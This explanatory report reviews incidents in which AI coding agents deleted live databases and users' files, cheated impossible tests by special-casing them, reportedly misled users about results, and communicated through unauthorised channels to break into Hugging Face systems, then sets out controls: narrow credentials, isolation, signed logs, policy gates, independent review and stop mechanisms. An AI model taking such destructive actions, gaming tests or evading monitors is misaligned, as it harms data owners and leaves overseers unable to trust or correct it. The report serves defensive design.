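In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. According to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four unnamed people, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. One source said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

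Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

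The two accounts of the December incident are more compatible than they sound. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer can have too much access, and an agent using that access can choose a drastic repair. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role, but that does not show that a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Only the record of the session could show how the agent came to do it. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

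In response, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that the engineer's permissions were not the only weakness.

### Deletions in July and September 2026

Three developers reported within days of each other in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, Bruno Lemos lost a production database, and Joey Kudish lost some files that he had backed up.

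OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on its coding agent Codex, called "a handful of reports" of the agent deleting users' home folders. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said the deletions mostly happened when users gave the agent full access and turned off its protections. The agent tried to use a temporary folder in place of the user's home folder, then deleted the real one by mistake.

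That could explain a Mac losing nearly everything, but not Lemos's case. *Production database servers*, a page in the public AI Incident Database, states that he had asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command that empties the users table and every table linked to it. The project's settings gave the live database's address as the test database, so a person who ran the same command would have erased the same data.

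OpenAI had warned of such behaviour two weeks before the launch. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, quotes OpenAI's safety document, according to which the model tended to assume an action was allowed unless the user had clearly prohibited it. OpenAI also warned in the document that the model could mislead users about its results, which is another reason to check an agent's explanation against the logs.

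On 28 July a different model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake. A developer had connected it directly to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, explains that the agent used Prisma, a program that compares database structures by wiping and rebuilding a disposable database. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two were missing afterwards because it rebuilt the structure from outdated files. The agent supplied the wrong address itself, whereas in Lemos's project the address was already wrong.

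After a few minutes the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out 11 repair jobs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten went well, but in the last the agent wrote a script to clear out an old test copy. That copy contained 614 links to folders of live files, and the script followed some of them, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The script protected links at the top level but not those further down, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live.

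The ten successful jobs gave little reason for reassurance. Even if all the jobs had been alike, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and only one job involved clearing out those links.

### Attackers and groups of agents

Attackers can also exploit the tools that companies use to build agents. In an incident dated 1 July 2026, a criminal group that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER got in through a vulnerable, internet-facing server running Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. The group used its own agent to reach a production database and demand a ransom, according to the AI Incident Database, and reportedly left the victim's systems unrecoverable. Fixing the vulnerability or taking the server off the public internet would have blocked that way in.

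Agents can also act together outside their task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

### Why audit failures are harder to see

All of these cases come from software. Deloitte Australia's 2025 refund concerned an advisory report, not an audit. An agent's error would matter most to investors if reviewers missed it and it reached a signed audit opinion.

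The lack of any such public case would be only weak evidence that none has happened. A missing database stops work within minutes, but a misstatement that an audit missed can stay hidden for years, and audit files are confidential. If a regulator investigates, it may attribute the failure to poor supervision by the partner and barely mention the agent, much as Amazon attributed its outage to user error.

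Suppose, to use invented figures, that agents' errors have led to ten wrong audit opinions, and that each has a 5% chance of becoming public within two years with the agent's part in it identified. Even with ten failures, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that no such case came to light in those two years.

### What was missing in each case

The table lists the missing controls that did most to allow or worsen the damage. A dash means the accounts cited above do not give that detail.

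| Case | Missing control | Who noticed or reported it | Time to detection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token limited to its task, and a delay before deletion | The founder | 10 minutes at most | Railway recovered the data after more than 30 hours |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | A narrower role, and a second person's approval | – | – | Service returned, after 13 hours by the disputed account |
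| Home folders and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Isolation of the agent from the user's own files | Users | – | Depended on the user's backups |
| Lemos's database, July 2026 | A test database separate from the live one | The developer | – | – |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Restricted access to the live database | The agent | A few minutes | Mostly recovered or rebuilt |
| Live project files, September 2026 | Isolation of the live files, and a copy elsewhere | The agent | – | The developer had no usable copy |
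| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | A secure Langflow server | Sysdig | – | Reportedly none |

Recovery depended largely on where the copies were stored. In September, the project's version history was in the same folders as the files, so the script destroyed much of it too. PocketOS had the same problem with its ordinary backups. Kudish could recover because the agent had not deleted his backups. Better instructions would not have solved this problem, since the September agent already had instructions to leave the originals alone.

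In two cases the agent reported the damage itself, which was useful but does not show that agents usually report their mistakes. The developers would soon have noticed an empty database or 48,000 missing files anyway. An agent that hid a subtler mistake might never appear in a table like this.

### What incident reports cannot establish

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the accounts do not include how many times agents did similar work safely. Suppose ten developers report a lost database in one month. That is one reported loss per 10,000 sessions if agents worked with live databases 100,000 times that month, but one per million if they did so ten million times. If only one victim in ten reported the loss, the true rate would be ten times higher in either case. OpenAI could count its agent's sessions, but "a handful of reports" gives neither the number of sessions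 nor the number of unreported losses.

Public registers are useful for finding cases, but counting their entries does not solve this, because the number of entries depends heavily on publicity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, on the personal website, is based on the developer's Reddit post and two write-ups by others. One write-up dates the event to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the deletions affected users "globally", in a summary labelled as AI-generated.

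The cases also do not show whether agents are worse than people. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, and the provider's chief executive took the blame. The fund would have lost everything it stored there without a backup at another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The article attributes the deletion to Google Cloud and does not mention an AI agent.

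Railway argues that a person hesitates before a dangerous command, while an agent calls the next tool. That is plausible, and the 103-second deletion left little time for anyone to step in, but Railway offers no counts to support the comparison. A fair test would compare how many times people and agents lose data per thousand changes, given the same permissions and similar tasks. It would also record how much data each incident destroyed, since agents could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm.

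Undisclosed incidents are the largest gap in the record. Crane had a reason to go public because he needed Railway's attention while his customers were in trouble. A large company with good backups can restore a database quietly. The Kiro case became public only because people talked to a newspaper. Near-misses are even less likely to be disclosed, although the FCA now expects British financial firms to report significant ones.

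Almost all the failures described here are also sudden and obvious, unlike the revenue error in the yearly plan. The maintenance company might correct that error the following year without learning that an agent had caused it, and so would have no incident to report.

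## Controls for agents that change and run software

In most of the reported incidents, an agent caused harm because it had access to something its task did not require, such as a live database. A more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes, but a company can also limit what an agent can do when it makes one.

Suppose the maintenance company has discovered the yearly plan's revenue error and asks an agent to fix it. The invoicing database stores the date of each bill but not the period of service it covers, so the program cannot spread the revenue over the year. The agent has to write a migration, a script that changes a database's structure and converts its existing data. The migration will add a start date and an end date to each of the 10,000 yearly contracts, fill them in, and eventually delete an old column they replace. The company can easily undo adding the dates, but not deleting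 the column.

### Access and isolation

An agent first needs its own account. If it uses a developer's account, the logs can't show which of them made a change, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the developer's. The case for separate accounts rests mainly on design reasoning, although the dispute over Amazon's agent Kiro, which used an engineer's role with unexpectedly broad permissions, illustrates the problem.

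Jarmak recommends that an agent's ordinary credentials let it read live data but not change it. To make a change, the agent would get a second credential that covers one named action on one target and expires after use. Read access needs limits too, because anything an agent can read may end up in its output. A migration agent, for example, may have no need for customers' bank details. But one organisation Jarmak cites found that agents with too little access made decisions based on incomplete information.

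The company should test both what each credential allows and what it blocks. The ordinary credential must not allow contract changes. The temporary one must allow the migration but not the deletion of the table. The evidence for narrow credentials comes from incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, where the founder did not know what his token could do. Jarmak found no controlled comparison.

The agent then develops the migration in an isolated test environment, with invented customers and no network route to the live system. Two of the July 2026 deletions also support this control, because in both a command meant for a disposable test database reached the live one.

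Such limits can make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with and without restrictions that the operating system enforced. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, allowed connections only to listed addresses, and made most of the file system read-only. Under this policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks had no solution that complied with the policy, so they could account for up to 7.9 points of an agent's loss.

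For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, removing administrator rights lowered the score by 15.3 points, and adding all the remaining restrictions lowered it by only 2.7 more. Those restrictions include the network limits that would keep a test command away from a live database, so they seem to offer protection with little further loss in performance. However, each agent attempted each task only three times, and the researchers did not measure how many accidents the limits prevented. The agents also discovered each limit only when a command failed, so performance might fall less if a company listed the limits in its agents' instructions.

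### Tests that the agent cannot edit

The pipeline should run the tests itself, because the Soei study found that agents sometimes finish without checking their work. The pipeline should also run tests that the agent cannot change. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than the "non-coding agents" in its comparison to modify tests and to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. If the agent replaces the ledger with a mock, a test can pass even though the real ledger would receive the wrong revenue.

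Protecting the test files is not enough to prevent cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass had to be a cheat, and the leading models of the time cheated frequently. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each passed fewer than 3%. Every time, the agent had written code that treated the faulty test as a special case. No agent left an edited test behind, so making the test files read-only would not have stopped these cheats.

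The migration agent could cheat in the same way. If it sees a test in which a £1,200 contract starting on 1 October must produce £300 of revenue by 31 December, it could write a rule that returns £300 for exactly that contract. A hidden test with a £1,500 contract starting on 1 September, which should produce £500, would expose the cheat.

Ghosh's tasks were impossible by design, so the 21.7% does not estimate how often the model would cheat on a task it could solve. But real tests sometimes contradict their specifications, and one of the unaltered tasks in the experiment had this fault.

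On 60 of the tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions, but only once after Ghosh added a sentence telling it not to write special cases for tests. Telling it that the session was recorded reduced the number to 6. Such a sentence takes almost no effort to add, but the agent can still ignore it.

Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case while they worked. When Ghosh asked for a final report, all three models disclosed it every time, 55 times in total. A pipeline should therefore require a final report from every agent. A reviewer can check such a disclosure against the code, but not an agent's explanation of its motives.

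### Provenance and independent review

The pipeline attaches a provenance record to the migration, listing the request, the agent's account, the model version, the starting code version, and the tests that ran. A service outside the agent's environment should sign this record. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh hid two actions from a simple keyword checker by rewriting a transcript stored where an agent could edit it. The signed log still contained both actions. The demonstration is evidence of a weakness in unsigned records, but it does not show that agents exploit it, and Sonnet never touched its transcript in a pilot of 40 runs.

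Knowing where code came from can also affect how people review it. Jarmak cites a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues of 28 developers. When the developers knew that a model had generated the code, they checked it more and repaired it better, but their mental workload increased. The effect may fade at a company where nearly every change is labeled as model-generated.

How much a review adds depends on how independent the reviewer is. Koch (2026) proposes a scale of independence in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*. At the lowest level, an agent checks its own work. The second level is a review in a fresh context, and the third is a review by a separate verifier whose requirements and tests the author cannot alter. The fourth is a review by someone with verified authority who cannot modify the code, the rules or the criteria, and the highest is a review by a separate qualified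 person, team or organisation. Koch notes that a second call to a model does not reach the upper levels just because it uses a different prompt or model.

An agent in a fresh context could look for contracts that the migration would convert wrongly, such as those with a mid-year upgrade. A person from outside the development team should then review the migration, which also helps satisfy the legal rules on segregation of duties. The scale is a design argument, but experiments on common-cause errors support its premise that a model is a weak check on a similar model.

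### From a proposal to an authorised change

So far the agent has produced a script and a report, and the pipeline has produced test results. Koch treats an agent's output as a claim. A separate mechanism, which the agent cannot alter, determines whether the evidence justifies changing the live database.

The mechanism must show that the evidence concerns this particular script. Koch ties each piece of evidence to a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. If the agent corrects one line after the tests pass, the digests no longer match and the pipeline must rerun the tests.

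Each source of evidence can support only certain claims. A test can show that a contract produces £300 of revenue, but not that a person authorised the migration. A passing result does not cancel a failing one for the same claim. If the script fails, the team cannot relax the criteria to let it through, although it can propose new criteria for later changes. A manager with the right authority may be able to allow an exception, but the record must show that someone waived the check, not that the script passed it.

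An approval can also go out of date, for example if the company changes its rules or withdraws the reviewer's authority the day after the reviewer approves the migration. Immediately before the script runs, the mechanism checks that neither the script nor the rules have changed since the approval, and that the approval is still valid and unused. If the connection then fails halfway through, the pipeline must, before trying again, read the database to find out which contracts the script has already converted.

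All of this is a design argument. Koch's code can apply these rules to prepared cases, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces defects in production. There is experimental evidence that an agent can finish a task without doing it acceptably. In a study cited by Jarmak, Zhou and colleagues planted risks in 328 workspace tasks. Agents behaved unsafely in 68% of 6,560 runs and still completed the task in about 97% of those unsafe runs.

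One control is a policy check, a program outside the agent's model that compares each proposed action with written rules. For example, a rule might block any command to delete a column from a live database unless a named person has approved it. The rule still applies if an attacker misleads the agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the check should always give the same answer to the same input, so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions.

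Fixed rules can miss unusual ways of writing a dangerous command. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore tests a hybrid, in which a model scores each action against a set of rules and fixed code uses the scores to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. It reports that stating the rules' boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. Enforcement increased running time by 35% to 104% in one experiment in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), partly because agents tried again after being blocked.

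*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends refusing changes when the policy check itself breaks down. Jarmak found that some scripts in an approval queue she had built went ahead even when a required component was missing. She advises teams to disable each component in a contained environment and see whether the gate still blocks the action.

### Release, recovery and stopping

The company puts the migration into production in stages. It adds the new columns, keeps the old one, and converts 20 contracts. An accountant compares the revenue from those contracts with their signed terms. The company then converts the other contracts in batches.

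If the figures are wrong, the pipeline automatically returns the program to its previous version. This works only while the old column still exists and the new version keeps it up to date. Restoring the whole database from a copy would be worse, because it would lose every payment and contract change made since the copy was taken.

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes letting an agent reverse a release on its own while the release handles no more than 20% of traffic. The authors report improvements in speed and reliability from a case study, but describe the results as anonymised or simulated. The case for gradual release and automatic rollback here therefore rests mainly on design arguments, although both are common practice.

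Incidents such as the PocketOS deletion provide stronger support for keeping backups out of the agent's reach. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent should allow it to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The company also has to look for indirect ways to gain that access, such as permission to create new credentials or take on an administrator's role. The agent can still see when the last backup succeeded, and the policy check can block the migration if that backup is too old.

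The company also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, for example by revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued commands. A person may be too slow to do this, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An automatic limit could stop the script when it changes more records than expected. Stopping halfway can also do damage, so each batch should either finish or leave the database as it was. The incidents show how little time people have to react, but the company won't know whether a particular stop mechanism works in time until it tests it.

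### How much an agent may do alone

Requiring approval for every step would make the agent almost useless. Under graded autonomy, an action needs more or less approval depending on what it can damage and whether anyone can undo it.

| Kind of action | Examples from the migration | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible and local | Editing the script, running it on invented customers | The agent proceeds, and the pipeline records the action |
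| Reversible and live, but small | Returning the first 20 contracts to the old version | The agent proceeds within a fixed limit |
| Costly or far-reaching | Converting all 10,000 contracts | The action waits for review and approval |
| Irreversible | Deleting the old column, emailing customers | A named person approves that exact action each time |

Changes to tests, permissions or approval rules also need a named person, even if they are easy to undo. They belong to what Barnes and colleagues call the control plane, where one change can weaken every later check.

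The company should classify an action by what it can reach, not by the agent's description of it. In July, an agent that was only trying to compare two database structures wiped a personal website's database.

Baqar and colleagues propose four tiers through which an agent could earn more autonomy. It first only makes recommendations, then acts with approval, then acts alone within narrow limits, and finally acts freely under continuous audit with a kill switch. To reach the last tier, it needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. That is too few deployments to show that an agent is this reliable. An agent that met both criteria could still have a true failure rate of about 10% and violate policy in 3% of future deployments.

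Jarmak would keep a separate record for each kind of action, since hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. The record must also include corrections. If a reviewer approves every database query after fixing its date range, the approval rate is 100%, even though every query would have been wrong without the fix. The agent's autonomy should be reassessed when its model changes, and some irreversible actions should always require human approval. Jarmak's version of graded autonomy is based on one practitioner's article and one controlled study of how well people understand agents, so the case for graded autonomy is still mostly a design argument.

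### Checking the security checkers

A company may use an agent to check each software change for security flaws and block any change that fails. The agent is then a control itself, and a model update could make it less effective without anyone noticing.

In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a program that decides whether a company can still rely on such an agent. The program accepts test results only if they match the agent's current configuration, including its model, its instructions and the code it examines. It then applies the company's policy and returns a verdict of pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. If the pipeline has no usable verdict by its deadline, the company's policy determines whether to hold the change or release it with a recorded exception. The maintenance company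 should hold the migration, which can wait a day, but might release an urgent security fix.

The researchers tested the program on RepoAudit, an agent that looks for bugs across a whole codebase. They ran RepoAudit 80 times on a small Python benchmark, 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. They then changed the policy or the model to check whether the verdict changed correctly. A stricter policy turned a pass with exceptions into a fail, and changing the model made the verdict inconclusive because the old results no longer applied.

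Updating one verdict after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 took at most 1.62 seconds, within the five-second limit that the researchers had set in advance. However, the 1,000 cases were copies of a single set of evidence, and the times exclude running RepoAudit. Speed was probably not the main difficulty anyway, because after a change of model the company needs new test results, which will take far longer than a few seconds to collect.

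The experiment also did not measure how many bugs RepoAudit finds. The program can avoid relying on out-of-date evidence, but it cannot correct wrong answers in a benchmark. Unlike Levy and Berger's prototype auditor, it is ordinary software with fixed rules, so a model update cannot degrade it.

Ghosh measured detection of cheating rather than security flaws. A language model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, each time because the agent had done something unusual, such as trying to download a package. Because the test included only 55 cheats, the judge could still miss about 5% of similar ones. It ran on Sonnet, the same model that had produced most of the cheats. Those cheats were all fairly plain, but the judge also caught all 140 cheats that Ghosh had scripted, some of which were deliberately disguised. A company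 could test its security agent in the same way by planting known flaws among many sound changes.

### Limits for swarms

If the company gives the work to 50 agents, it needs limits beyond the controls on each one, starting with delegation. An agent should not be able to give a helper more access than it has itself, or escape a rule by passing on the work. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), policy obligations stay attached to a task when one agent delegates it to another. If deleting the old column needs a named person's approval, it still needs that approval when a helper proposes it.

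Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read customers' details and another can send email, together they could leak those details. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes a shared record of which agents have used which kinds of data, so that the policy check could block the email. But *Agent Operating Systems* warns that recognising a harmful pattern across many permitted actions may require statistical methods, which can be wrong. The Hugging Face break-in, where agents communicated through unauthorised channels, shows that a company also has to restrict how agents reach each other. Only design arguments support these particular safeguards.

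The third limit is on the total rate of change. If each of 50 agents may alter 100 live records an hour, together they could alter half of the 10,000 contracts in an hour. The company therefore needs a limit for the whole swarm as well as one for each agent. The swarm's limit should also depend on how many changes reviewers can properly read. No experiment cited here indicates where to set it.

Agents that work at the same time can also overwrite each other's changes. Jarmak reports that a controller in her own system gave several agents the wrong starting version of the code. An automatic check blocked one agent's commit, but others had already begun work. The repaired system rebuilds a workspace that has the wrong version if it contains no work. If it contains work that the system cannot safely move, the system stops with an error.

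A delayed agent creates a similar problem. If an agent stalls while converting 500 contracts and the orchestrator gives the batch to another agent, the first may resume and overwrite the second's work. To prevent this, the orchestrator can number each assignment, and the database can reject any change that carries an old number. This technique, called epoch fencing, works even if the first agent doesn't detect that its job was reassigned. It won't detect two migrations that are each correct but incompatible with each other, so the pipeline also has to test them together. Jarmak's case is a single incident without a failure rate, and the remedies are based on design arguments.

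### When approvals become a formality

A person who has to approve hundreds of actions may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also from Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

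In tests reported by the website Hyrax, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in these results, since customers can use its product more when it interrupts them less, but the decline within sessions fits the pressure on reviewers in the field data.

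One response is to route decisions by risk so that people review fewer of them. OpenAI lets its coding agents carry out low-risk actions freely and stops higher-risk ones for review. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command, although plans may also contain more to object to. A person could therefore approve the migration plan once instead of 200 separate commands.

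Some of the routing can be automatic. OpenAI uses a separate model call to decide whether an agent may cross a boundary, because the working agent, under pressure to finish its task, may treat the boundary as an obstacle. Routing only suspicious cases to people also has some experimental support. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which this raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment tested agents that misbehaved covertly in an artificial setting, not ordinary code review.

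The other approach is to rely less on approval. If agents attempted 1,000 dangerous commands and the test results held, people would let through about 864 and the classifier about 110. None of the commands could damage the live database if the agents had no way to reach it. OpenAI therefore sets technical limits on what an agent can do separately from the rules for when it must ask for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even when the classifier is on, because the classifier may still allow some risky actions.

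These replies are convincing for deletions and leaks, where the company can identify the dangerous actions in advance. They do not show whether the person who receives the remaining decisions can judge them. Jarmak cites Green's review of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people generally could not perform the role the policies gave them. The command tests also do not show how many migration plans someone can review in a day before their attention declines.

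Routing also works only if the company can tell which changes are risky. The edit that caused the yearly plan's revenue error deleted nothing and needed no unusual permission, so an automatic classifier would probably have let it through. The company could send every change that affects the ledger to a person, but many changes to an invoicing program do, so the reviewers might soon be overloaded again.

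## Controls for agents that gather audit evidence

Most controls on a coding agent limit the damage it can do to a live system. An agent that gathers audit evidence can do harm with only read access, by reporting that revenue is correct when it is not. Nobody can roll back an audit opinion once investors have acted on it, so an audit firm has to establish that the agent's output is good enough before the partner signs.

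The FRC sorts the safeguards into four groups: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. It suggests that some work in each group may be appropriate for every tool. The firm decides how much, since more work in one group can justify less in another. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group with members from eight audit firms helped develop the guidance. The advice is therefore probably practical, but neither document measures how much any safeguard reduces errors.

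### Design, staff rules and review

The firm first decides which tasks to leave to people. It then splits the rest into steps small enough for the model to do well, and has an ordinary program do the arithmetic. Fixed rules can reject an output that cites no source or falls outside a plausible range. The FRC also suggests a step that compares the finished output with the original goal, because each step can look sensible while the result fails to answer the auditor's question. Training the model further on the firm's own data can undermine any reliance on the vendor's tests of the original model.

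Staff education and governance determine who may use the tool, for what and how. The firm tells auditors when the tool is suitable and which faults testing found. It also decides whether they may write their own prompts. If they may, central testing provides less confidence because it did not cover those prompts, and review may have to be more extensive. One of the FRC's reasons for stricter rules on a tool is that reviewers may not reliably spot its deficient outputs, which seems right because adding reviewers who can't see a fault would not help.

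Review covers the agent's final output, while oversight takes place as the agent works. The firm can set control points when an intermediate result is ready, before the agent takes certain actions, or after a certain amount of time or work. Someone reviewing an agent's list of audit risks might write their own list before opening it. This takes longer, but a reviewer who starts from the agent's list is more likely to notice errors than omissions.

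### Certification

A firm certifies a tool for a stated use, so an agent certified to choose which contracts to test needs a separate certification to conclude that the revenue from those contracts is right. The firm can define the use more broadly and carry out fewer certifications, but each will need more work.

The certifying team first examines what goes into the tool. It can check the prompts in the firm's library and whether the information sources the tool consults are complete, accurate and relevant. It cannot check prompts that auditors will write later, and usually cannot obtain the vendor's training data. The team then examines how the components fit together and, where possible, the logic of each one. The FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to inspect the logic of a component it bought, but this may affect how much testing the firm needs to do.

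The guidance lists four kinds of test case. The examples here are invented, for an agent that reads maintenance contracts.

| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A standard monthly contract |
| Edge case | A yearly contract with a signature on 31 December and service from 1 January |
| Diverse cases | A scan with handwritten amendments, or a contract that calls a refund a "credit" |
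| Known problem | A contract with no start date, to see whether the agent admits that it cannot tell |

Testing diverse cases matters because it is hard to predict where an opaque model will do badly. The team can also test components separately and put control points at the weak ones. For example, if the agent copies dates correctly but often misjudges refund clauses, a person should check those clauses.

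Before fully certifying a tool, the firm can release it to a few teams. These teams often also carry out the usual procedures in full, so the audit opinion does not depend on the tool. This is a good way to collect the mistakes the agent makes on real audits, provided somebody compares the two sets of results and records the differences. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of how the six largest UK firms certified automated tools found that some ran pilots on lower-risk audits. Choosing these audits protects investors, but a tool that does well on simple companies may do worse on complicated ones.

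After release, the firm should monitor the quality of the outputs and any patterns of failure. When the FRC collected its information in 2024, the six firms mainly monitored how many teams used a tool, not how it affected audit quality. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates.

The firms typically recertified a tool when it changed, and relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. Two firms required owners to confirm every year whether the tool had changed significantly, and one set a maximum of three years between certifications. These arrangements suit software that changes only when the firm changes it. A vendor may update a rented model without telling the owner, and three years is too long to wait for a model that changes every few months. Scheduled readiness checks like Levy and Berger's would suit such a model better. Current practice may be better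 than the review suggests, because in 2024 these firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids, not for gathering evidence.

### The FRC's contract-review example

The FRC's example of a tool that scores contracts for risk combines these safeguards. The tool divides each contract into numbered passages, and a language model extracts those that may indicate risk. Some indicators, such as a refund clause or a term above a set length, need little interpretation. The model uses a separate prewritten prompt to evaluate each indicator that needs judgement, such as whether the company delivers its service over time. An ordinary program then calculates the score that determines whether the auditor tests the contract.

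The output can be deficient because the prompt specifies the wrong passages, the model extracts the wrong ones or misjudges them, or the weights or threshold are wrong. Accounting specialists therefore help to write the prompts and set the weights. The certifying team tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool, using contracts from different sectors and with different terminology. The team includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to check whether the model refers them to a person.

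When the tool is in use, the only control points are the cases that the model flags as uncertain. The auditor responds to these flags and considers whether the selection fits what they know about the company, but does not check each contract's classification. They then test the selected contracts for the risks that the tool identified, and watch for signs that it is misclassifying contracts.

Suppose the maintenance company's auditor uses this tool, and the specialists have given little weight to services delivered over time because nearly all contracts include them. The yearly contracts have no bonus or refund clause and are not especially long, so all 10,000 get low scores. None of the scores is uncertain, so the tool refers no contracts to the auditor. The tool works as designed but selects none of the contracts behind the £9 million error. An auditor who knows that the company launched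 a yearly plan should ask why the sample contains no yearly contracts.

The FRC reasons that, since nobody reviews the classifications one by one, the tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance in use. This is true only if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts. If they don't, no reviewer will be there to correct the tool's errors. The example partly addresses this by requiring teams to check that the company and its contracts meet set criteria before they use the tool.

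Another hypothetical example, in the FRC's documentation guidance, shows how an auditor might notice that a tool is sorting items wrongly. A tool flags some ledger entries because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description at that time. The auditors find that the amounts are correct. They then suspect that the unusual entries are the others with that description, and find that those are genuine transactions with the wrong description. They would have missed this if they had only cleared the flagged entries.

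### Further safeguards for a swarm

People designed the contract tool's whole workflow, but in a swarm like KPMG's, agents suggest next steps and work with each other, so a reviewer cannot tell from the design how the agents reached a conclusion. A firm would need further safeguards for a swarm, though the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about the system's design.

Every conclusion needs a record that leads back to its source documents. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its log into a map. A reviewer starts from a final claim and follows links back to the files and calculations behind it, and to any checks on them. The links have types, which distinguish a file the agent used from a finding that supports the claim. With a plain log, the reviewer has to reconstruct these connections by hand, which takes more work the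 longer the session is.

Only the bottom layer of the map comes mechanically from the log. A language model groups the records and draws the links, so a link marked "supports" is the model's interpretation. Kim, Miao and Liu acknowledge this and let the reviewer open the original records. They demonstrate the program on two sessions, too few to show whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

People should also redo a random sample of the agents' work from the source documents, without seeing the agents' answers. If an auditor redoes 15 contracts that the agents passed and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 18%. A firm that did this on 200 audits would have 3,000 results, and if all were correct and independent, they would support an average error rate below 0.1% across clients. But at a client where the agents misread 5% of the contracts, a sample of 15 would still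 contain no errors 46% of the time.

A critic, an agent that looks for reasons why a conclusion is wrong, should not share the worker's model or sources. Separate sources are probably more important, as they were in the simulation of three reviewers. If the worker took revenue from the client's billing report, the critic should start from signed contracts and bank records and avoid the client's explanations at first. Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the accounting firm MHA, said in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft technical papers, including preliminary assessments of accounting treatments. If the worker and the critic both read such a paper, they could adopt the same mistake.

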